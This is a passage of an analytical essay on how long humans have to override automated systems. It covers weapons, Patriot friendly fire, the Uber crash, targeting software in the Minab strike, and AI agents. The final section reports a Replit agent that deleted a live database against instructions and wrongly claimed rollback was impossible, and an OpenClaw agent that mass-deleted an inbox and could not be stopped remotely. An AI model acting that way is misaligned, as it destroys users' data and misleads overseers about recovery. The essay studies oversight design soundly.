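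The dive still has a point after which the operator can no longer spare the target, and saving the aircraft requires acting even earlier. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the aircraft dives vertically at 100 m per second and can turn with an acceleration of 30 m per second squared. Pulling out takes about 330 m of height, so it must begin at least 3.3 seconds before impact. Steering 50 m to one side takes only about 1.8 seconds. Between 3.3 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the operator can still spare the target but will lose the aircraft, which will explode nearby. The operator's reaction time and the delay in the data link add to both times.

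*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examines 24 types of loitering munition, which at least 16 states have acquired, and their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertise a "wave-off" function for many of them. In principle, the operator of a weapon like the Harop can exercise control at four points: choosing the area where it circles, changing its route, inspecting the target before approving the attack, and calling the attack off.

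The older Harpy, from the same manufacturer, searches for enemy radars and can dive on one without further human approval. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy can break off by itself and go back to circling. Its abort therefore depends on the target's signal, and the enemy crew are best placed to trigger it by switching off their radar.

Bode and Watts doubt that the operator's four chances give much control in practice. When operators launch the weapon, they may not know when or where it will strike. The longer it flies and the wider the area it covers, the harder it is to predict what it will encounter, particularly in a town. Where software picks out possible targets, the operator's role may be reduced to agreeing with it. In a 2023 commentary for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), they argue that operators sometimes lack the situational awareness to question the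 weapon's suggestions. They conclude that human control over particular attacks may become "more nominal than meaningful".

Bode and Watts rely on public sources, which provide better evidence of how manufacturers describe these weapons than of how soldiers use them. They say these sources do not allow them to establish how much control operators really have, or when anyone has used the Harpy or Harop in an autonomous mode. They also have no figures on how often operators call off an attack, or how often they should have. Both the claim that control has become nominal and the manufacturers' claim that it is real are therefore plausible but unproven.

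The Kabul strike gives some support to the doubters, although it involved an ordinary missile and no target-picking software. The strike cell could have held its fire at any moment in eight hours of surveillance, which is longer than a Harop can circle after a wave-off. That time did not help, because the people watching had already misread what they saw. A wave-off function gives an operator more time to act on a doubt, so it helps only if someone doubts the target.

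Bode and Watts want states to require a person to assess each attack directly and in real time, and to limit how long such weapons may fly and how large an area they may search. These limits would make the operator's task easier, which a wave-off button cannot do. An operator who has watched one road for 20 minutes has a fair chance of noticing that a bus doesn't belong there, while one whose weapon has just arrived over an unfamiliar town has little to compare the picture with.

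## How long people need to notice, decide and act

Even with a clear picture, a working link and a stop button, an operator has to act before the override window closes. The human share of the time budget covers four steps: noticing a change, understanding what it means, deciding what to do, and moving a hand or foot to do it. Noticing and understanding are both part of *n*, but they can fail separately, because people can notice a warning and misread it.

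### Why steering is faster than monitoring

The Fritz-X bombardier was already watching and steering when an error appeared, and he knew from his last correction how the bomb was responding. He expected to make another correction within seconds, so a drifting flare did not surprise him. He also had to concentrate for only about half a minute.

This head start applied only to aiming errors. The flare could not have shown him whether the ship below was friendly, and following the flare so closely would have made him less likely to notice anything else.

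A person who monitors an automatic system has little to do most of the time. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the US Army's Patriot and other air defence systems. Hawley writes that people who have only been monitoring are slower to detect unusual events and take longer to regain control, because they first have to work out what the system has been doing. In 2004 an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep Patriot crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

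People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, according to research cited in the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Suppose, with invented figures, that a system fails once every 1,000 hours and its operator catches nine failures in ten. One failure gets through every 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, but the operator, seeing failures so rarely, now catches only half of them. One failure gets through every 20,000 hours, so the accident rate has only halved even though the system fails a tenth as often.

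### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, was coming directly towards them. The battery sent the aircraft an automatic request to identify itself and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

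The official summary gives no more precise timing than that minute. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time and destroyed the Tornado from 25 km away.

The battery's crew noticed the symbol easily but misunderstood it, and they lacked most of the information that could have corrected them. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado beginning its descent. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through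 a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The Ministry of Defence concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved it. But the system's wrong classification led the crew operating it to believe that a missile was heading for them and that they had little time to act, so waiting seemed the most dangerous choice.

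The crew could have doubted the symbol on statistical grounds. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that phase of the war, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft. The Tornado was therefore the only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third would have been false.

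The crew's training did not prepare them to think this way, because it covered generic threats more than those specific to Iraq and gave little practice in recognising false alarms. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is consistent with the British inquiry, which listed the rules and the training themselves among the contributory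 factors.

### When extra time does not help

More time might not have been enough. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* had about four minutes between detecting an Iranian aircraft on radar and deciding to fire. The aircraft they shot down was an airliner with 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, notes that the ship's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

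The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not its rate of change. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, controllers had to compare readings taken at different times, either in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. During the system's development, an engineer who had used earlier versions of the equipment in the Vietnam War had argued for a rate-of-change display. This might not have prevented the mistake, because the crew may have misread falling distance as falling altitude, or called up a track number that the computer had just reassigned to another aircraft.

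After the loss of the Tornado, American commanders in Iraq wanted a chance to review each Patriot launch before it happened. Hawley explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but kept their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. About a week later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for a possible shot, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile hit it, killing the pilot.

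The officer had time to think, but his order had an effect he did not intend. Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and attributes it to hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft, and a crew that thinks its interceptor is chasing a ballistic missile has no reason to abort it.

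### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car's sensors and cameras recorded the last seconds in detail.

| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
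|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman; software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Class switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Software registers an emergency; one-second braking delay begins | Looking down |
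| About 1 s | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Delay ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Automated driving disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman early, but the software could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict her path.

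Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. But no alert sounded when the delay began, so an operator who had not already seen the danger would not know it had started. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The alert sounded when the car was less than 4 m from the woman.

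The operator turned the wheel within about a second of looking up, which is quick, but she had not been watching the road for the previous five seconds. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and about five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second person in each car.

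An attentive operator would probably have had time to stop. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 m from the point of collision, with the woman within a driver's normal field of view. The NTSB gave an attentive driver 1.9 seconds from then to start braking hard, apparently by subtracting the roughly two seconds that a full stop takes. That limit looks too strict, because a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time without slowing. At the hardest braking the road allowed, the Volvo needed about 21 m to stop. It could have travelled the other 53 m without slowing, which would have given the operator about 2.7 seconds to start braking.

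By the same calculation, the car could have stopped short of the woman only if it had braked by about 1.1 seconds before impact, roughly when the operator looked up. The software had registered the emergency a tenth of a second earlier. If the car had braked as hard as it could then, it might just have stopped in time, or at least hit her much more slowly, but the built-in delay kept it from doing so.

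Volvo's simulations suggest the same. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In the simulations, the factory system alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research organisation's track test also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow considerably.

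Even 2.7 seconds is not much time for someone supervising automation. Unlike a driver, who can brake on seeing a person in the road, a supervisor also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber made this harder by expecting its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so a careful operator might have spent part of the 2.7 seconds waiting to see what the car would do.

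When Uber resumed testing, it removed the braking delay and put a second person back in the car. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds. The company also cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, at which the car would have taken 6.6 seconds to cover the same 74 m. Driving more slowly is one of the few ways to give every operator more time, including those who are slow to notice.

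### How long drivers take to resume control

The time drivers need to take back control from an automated car varies widely. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, many done in simulators. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different groups ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when the alert was a sound or vibration, and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone. Times also tended to vary more within groups that had longer averages.

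Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control, and between about 3 and 21 seconds when they had been reading. They could take their time, so the longest figures do not show how they would respond to a hazard.

A warning timed for the average driver, 2.7 seconds before a hazard, would come too late for the many drivers who are slower, even before allowing for the time the car needs to stop. Uber's alert gave its operator 0.2 seconds, less than a third of the fastest group's average.

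Takeover time can also make people look readier than they are, because researchers usually measure it only up to the driver's first action, such as touching the brake or turning the wheel. A driver can grab the wheel within a second of an alarm and still not know what is in the next lane. An overseer of AI agents may need far longer to understand the situation. If an alert arrives after an agent has taken 200 steps, and each takes three seconds to read, the overseer needs ten minutes just to find out what happened.

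### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The article sets no minimum time for a person to intervene and no specific test of whether people succeed. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures defined beforehand. A provider could choose intervention time as one of these measures, but the Act does not require this.

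Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments, delays this to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, the article would not directly cover a Patriot battery or a self-driving car, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes and leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle-approval rules.

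States meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons. Their draft text of May 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on a weapon's targets and on how long and over what area it operates. Like the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the draft did not specify how many seconds an operator must have to intervene. It also set no pass mark for showing that an operator can intervene in time.

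Regulators can set a minimum response time for a particular task, but a single number for all weapons or all AI systems would make little sense, because a minute may be plenty for one task and too short for another. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop. Ten seconds would have been too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but the car does not depend on their response, because it can stop by itself.

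A requirement for human control can become a formality if it has no number or test attached. Hawley says that American air defence systems operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect, and people considered it met even when that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

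A better rule would require developers to stage failures without warning and measure how often operators respond in time. This would take many trials. If operators catch all 20 staged failures, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show that it is below 1 per cent, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

The failures also have to come as a surprise. *Machine Failing* describes sea trials of the air defence system used on the *Vincennes* in which threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the test area signalled that an attack would soon follow. This gave the crews a head start that an operator on an ordinary watch would not have.

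## Errors fixed before release

Even an operator who reacts instantly will let a weapon hit the wrong building if they believe it is the right one and nothing on the screen contradicts that. The Patriot crew in Kuwait similarly fired at a friendly aircraft because they took it for a missile.

A Fritz-X bombardier could see a badly aimed bomb going wide, even if the error was too large to correct. But if the crew had mistaken a friendly ship for an enemy, he had no reason to steer away from it, and each good correction brought the bomb closer to the ship.

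Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the people watching come to doubt one of those ten while the weapon is in flight. Even if they can always divert a weapon, they spare only that one target. A review that catches half of the errors before release spares five.

### How a target gets from data to release

The US military's main software for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to attack a target and suggests a weapon and a direction of attack.

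The next step is nomination, when an analyst or a program proposes a target. The New York Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not create targets directly.

People then review the nomination. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes how this worked in the American air war against the Islamic State. Officers had to be reasonably certain that the target served the enemy, and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate to the military gain. For a *deliberate* strike, planned in advance, analysts often studied weeks or months of video and used a computer to estimate civilian casualties. For a *dynamic* strike, carried out within minutes or hours of finding the target, they might rely on a quick look at a video feed. After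 a legal review and an officer's approval, the pilot could still abort until moments before firing.

People can correct a mistake at every stage, but it costs more as the strike approaches.

| Stage | What a person can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Correct the record of what the site is | A few minutes of an analyst's time |
| Nomination | Leave the site off the list | One fewer target |
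| Review | Ask for a new image or another opinion | Hours or days of delay |
| Approval | Refuse or postpone the strike | Perhaps the chance to strike at all |
| After release | Divert the weapon, if it accepts commands | The weapon, and any harm where it lands |

Correcting the target's record takes the least effort and protects every later plan that uses it. But it is easy to neglect, because the record may be one of thousands and may not matter for years. People pay close attention to the target when they approve a plan, but they may see only a summary that already calls it a military base.

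### The school in Minab

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab was hit that day. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

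By 26 November, the Pentagon had not published an account of what went wrong, although lawmakers had demanded the investigation's findings in July. In March, anonymous officials told reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. On 19 May, the head of US Central Command said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that investigators had submitted their findings in April, and that the command then needed to look further because the failures went back years.

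Information about the causes therefore comes from the press, and mostly from unnamed officials. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances and a playground. At least some analysts had noticed the changes years earlier, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

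People may have had a later chance to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If this is right, the software prompted its users to question the target but let them continue without responding.

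The reports differ on how much AI contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite images. It adds that the military currently uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus, who was not part of the inquiry, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

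These accounts are compatible. People could have misclassified the site years ago, Maven could have recommended it based on that record, and an officer could then have approved it. The recommendation would have added no independent evidence, but the officer might easily have taken it as a second opinion. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true if Maven worked as designed on bad data, but it would not settle whether a system that recommends targets should check how old its data are.

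The weapon was reportedly a Tomahawk cruise missile, which makes the comparison with the Fritz-X unusually close. Recent versions can receive a new target by satellite during flight. At about 880 km/h, a missile launched from an assumed 500 km away flies for about 34 minutes, some 60 times as long as a Fritz-X took to fall. Even if this missile could accept new commands, the extra time would have helped only if someone learned during the flight that the site was a school.

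Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the strike broke the laws of war and was more than "a blameless mistake", because the military has to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. If CNN's sources are right, the ignored warnings support this argument. Taking a new satellite image of a fixed site is a very feasible precaution, especially since the Americans chose the day the war began.

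### Targets per day and time per target

It is tempting to work out the review time from the number of strikes. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in a day leave about 86 seconds each. But this assumes that one team reviewed every target, one after another, on the day of the attack. The average review time is really

time per target = total hours of review ÷ number of targets

If 100 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each target could get 2.4 hours. If those teams had instead worked on the list eight hours a day for the 30 days before the war, each target could have had 24 hours. The number of strikes per day is the same in all three cases.

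Much of the review in Iran probably took place earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing potential targets there for several years but added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, so some targets may have had far less review than others. By the end of the first month the total had reached 13,000, or roughly 400 a day after the opening day. Planners starting with a stock of prepared targets could explain the slower pace, but so could a limited supply of weapons.

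Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small". He may well be right, but he gives no figure, and the review time can't be calculated from the strike rate.

The average also doesn't show when the review took place. Suppose 1 per cent of military sites pass into civilian use each year. If analysts last checked a list of 1,000 sites ten years ago, about 96 will have changed. If they checked it last month, the expected number is less than one. A thorough review ten years ago would therefore protect civilians less than a brief look last week. The Intercept (2026) quotes a description of proper practice in which planners corroborate the intelligence, then assess the target and any civilians nearby as close to real time as possible.

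An earlier dispute, over the Israeli system Lavender, did involve a claimed review time. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army relied heavily on it early in the war after a sample check found it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

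The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal and military criteria. The two accounts partly concern different things, since the army described its rules and the officer described his practice. Neither the rule nor one officer's recollection shows how long analysts typically spent examining a target. Records of how long they kept each file open, and what else they consulted, would help settle the question, but the army has not published any.

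### The same errors before AI

Militaries made these mistakes long before they had software to recommend targets. Khan and the New York Times obtained 1,311 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The assessments cover strikes from September 2014 to January 2018, and the Pentagon did not use Maven's image-recognition software in the field until the end of that period. The military judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties.

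In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians died after entering the target area while the weapon was on its way, much like the people who got out of the cars at Al Hatra. A faster or better-informed abort could prevent such deaths. Khan argues that many could also have been avoided before release, for instance if the camera had shown a wider area.

The strikes that killed many people at once more often went wrong earlier. The Times visited 60 of the credible sites and about three dozen others, and found two main errors.

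| Error | Share of incidents at sites visited | Share of deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to detect civilians who were there | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 17% | Nearly a third |

The shares of deaths and injuries add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, presumably because some strikes involved both errors. The sites were not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for the whole air war. Mistaken identity accounts for only 4 per cent of cases in the Pentagon's records. But the military interviewed witnesses or survivors in just two cases, and it is hard to tell from the air that a dead man was not a fighter.

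Mistaken identity was just as common at these sites in strikes planned far ahead as in those planned with less time. A case in Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017 closely resembles what reporters have described in Minab. The military bombed two supposed Islamic State headquarters, each based on a single report that was months old. Commanders had identified the targets earlier and then waited for allied troops to approach the city. The file on one building even included a warning that there was "insufficient" evidence that only the enemy used it. The strikes killed at least ten civilians.

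Near Raqqa in November 2016, a task force bombed what it believed was an explosives factory, partly because it had seen white bags there. After reports of civilian deaths, analysts reviewed six months of images and concluded that the place was more likely a cotton gin. They could have done this review just as easily before the strike. The operators had also mistaken reflections from a nearby building for explosions, which seemed to confirm their theory and helped them get approval for more strikes.

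It is hard to blame AI for the basic failure in Minab, because in Khan's evidence old intelligence and confirmation bias were enough to produce similar disasters without it. Software can still make the problem bigger. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error".

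### When people defer to a machine

Software may also make reviewers less likely to challenge an assumption. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence, or one's own judgement, points the other way. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

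The effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew more. Whether people changed their answers also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

The pattern suggests that a short introduction to an AI tool could be worse than none if it gives people confidence in the tool without teaching them where it fails. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey. Professional analysts have more training and more at stake, but they also have deadlines and commanders waiting for targets, so their bias could be weaker or stronger than the public's.

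A modest bias can undo much of the benefit of review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a reviewer working independently would catch 40 of them. If the reviewer instead accepts half of those 40 because the software recommended them, the reviewer approves 30 wrong targets rather than 10. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, which would at least make any change of mind visible. If the reviewers at Minab worked from the same outdated record as the software, this would not have helped there.

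### Whether faster analysis leaves more time to check

Defenders of these systems can reply that speed helps reviewers, because analysts have more time to think about the evidence if software gathers it in minutes. Suppose a team needs ten hours per target, eight to collect information and two to judge it, and software cuts the collecting to one hour. Commanders can then have the team handle the same number of targets and spend nine hours judging each one, more than four times as long as before, or keep to two hours of judgement and handle more than three times as many targets.

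Software can also look for the kind of mistake that people reportedly made in Minab. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software will automatically compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed sites are wrong, and that the check flags eight of these along with 5 per cent of the correct ones. Analysts would have about 58 sites to examine, which at half an hour each would take 29 hours, or about a day for four people. Public maps can be out of date, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a flag should lead to a closer look and not automatically remove the target.

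The objection is therefore right about what the technology could do, but the evidence on how militaries use it is less encouraging. Feldstein says they deploy targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Lewis told Khan in 2021, before the current generation of AI, that the military develops new capabilities but does not "use them to buy down risk for civilians", and instead makes attacks it could not have made before. He now says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Both men are critics, and neither offers figures on how analysts spend the time they save. But their account fits the case of the software company that doubled its output with AI, where human review did not keep pace.

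Commanders could reserve some of the saved time for checks by making them a condition of approval. The targeting software might, for example, block a fixed site from being sent for approval if nobody had examined an image of it in the past 30 days. A hurried planner could not dismiss this step as they could a warning. The delay would matter little for a building, which is unlikely to move while an analyst takes another look, but the rule would need an exception for urgent threats.

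## When an AI agent's action takes effect and what can be undone

A bomb crew commits itself once, at release, but an AI agent may do so hundreds of times in one task because each file it changes, message it sends or payment it makes takes effect separately. An overseer who misses one action may still be able to prevent the next, and can sometimes undo the missed one.

### The agent's cycle

An AI agent works in a loop. A language model receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, then generates its next action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The command takes effect only when a separate program, often called a *harness*, runs it. The harness then adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished or somebody stops the loop.

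An agent's action takes effect when the harness, or another computer it contacts, carries out the command. Until then, software can inspect the command, hold it for approval or discard it. If the command goes to another company's server, the overseer may lose control of it as soon as it is sent, even if the server takes several seconds to finish.

An overseer who types "stop" into the chat only adds text for the model to read. Depending on the design, the model may not see it until the current command, or the whole task, has finished. Shutting down the harness is more reliable because it prevents further commands whatever the model writes next, but it doesn't cancel commands already sent.

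How much an overseer can save depends on how much each of the agent's actions changes at once. Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting 1,000 files at a rate of ten a minute, and the overseer takes 90 seconds to notice and stop it. The overseer loses 15 files and saves 985. If the agent instead deletes the folder containing all 1,000 files with a single command, they are all gone before the overseer can react.

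### Reversing an action and making up for it

An action is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state, such as the previous version of a document. It is *compensable* if a new action can offset its effect without erasing it, as a refund does for a mistaken charge. Some actions are neither reversible nor compensable.

| Action | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has a version history | Restore the previous version | Decisions people made using the edited file |
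| Moving an email to the trash | Move it back | A late reply |
| Charging a customer twice | Refund the second charge | Overdraft fees, annoyance |
| Sending a false message | Send a correction | The first message, which people have read |
| Copying private data to an outsider | Ask the outsider to delete it | Copies nobody knows about |
| Deleting the only backup | None | The loss |

Whether a command is reversible can depend on where it runs. Deleting a database, for example, is reversible only if a recent copy exists elsewhere. It can also depend on time. Gmail normally keeps messages in its trash for 30 days, so someone must notice a wrong deletion within that period to reverse it. Unlike the Fritz-X, reversible software actions therefore have a second override window, which opens at the commit and closes when the old copy expires.

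In *Sagas* (1987), database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into steps and pairing each step with a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and then a hotel but can't find a hire car, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. Steps with no compensating action should therefore come last. An agent that tells a client "your trip is confirmed" before trying to book the car has taken its least reversible step too early.

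### The Replit database

In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his production database, which held live data, during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also ignored his written instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

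Lemkin could no longer prevent the deletion once the command ran, and he didn't know about it until afterward. His instruction was part of the text the model read, so it could influence the model's choice but could not block a command. If the harness had required his approval, the command would not have run without it.

The deletion could still be undone. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote the same day, in a post that LatestLY reproduced, that "the rollback did work". The agent's claim also conflicts with documentation quoted by The Stack, which describes rollback as covering "any database changes". According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups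 and called restoring them a "one-click" operation. Lemkin got his data back, but Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so it may have been less simple than Masad suggested.

Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database from scratch, or waited until the backups expired. After an accident, the overseer should ask the company that stores the data what it can recover, rather than rely on the agent.

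Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. If the separation works, an agent in development cannot reach live data even if it disregards an instruction.

### Stopping an agent from a phone

Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had the opposite problem in February 2026. She could see what her agent was doing but could not stop it. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions by chat message, and told it to confirm before acting. On 23 February she posted that it had begun "speedrun deleting" her inbox.

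Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it earned her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She believes the larger inbox triggered *compaction*. A language model can read only so much text at once, so when the record grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her view that the agent lost the instruction to seek approval this way. The explanation is plausible, and it shows a weakness of test copies, because a small test will not reveal a failure that occurs only with a large amount of data.

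Willison (2026) describes one of Yue's screenshots, in which she asks the agent at 6:00 PM what it is doing while it runs commands to trash everything older than 15 February that is not on a list of messages to keep. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later told the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

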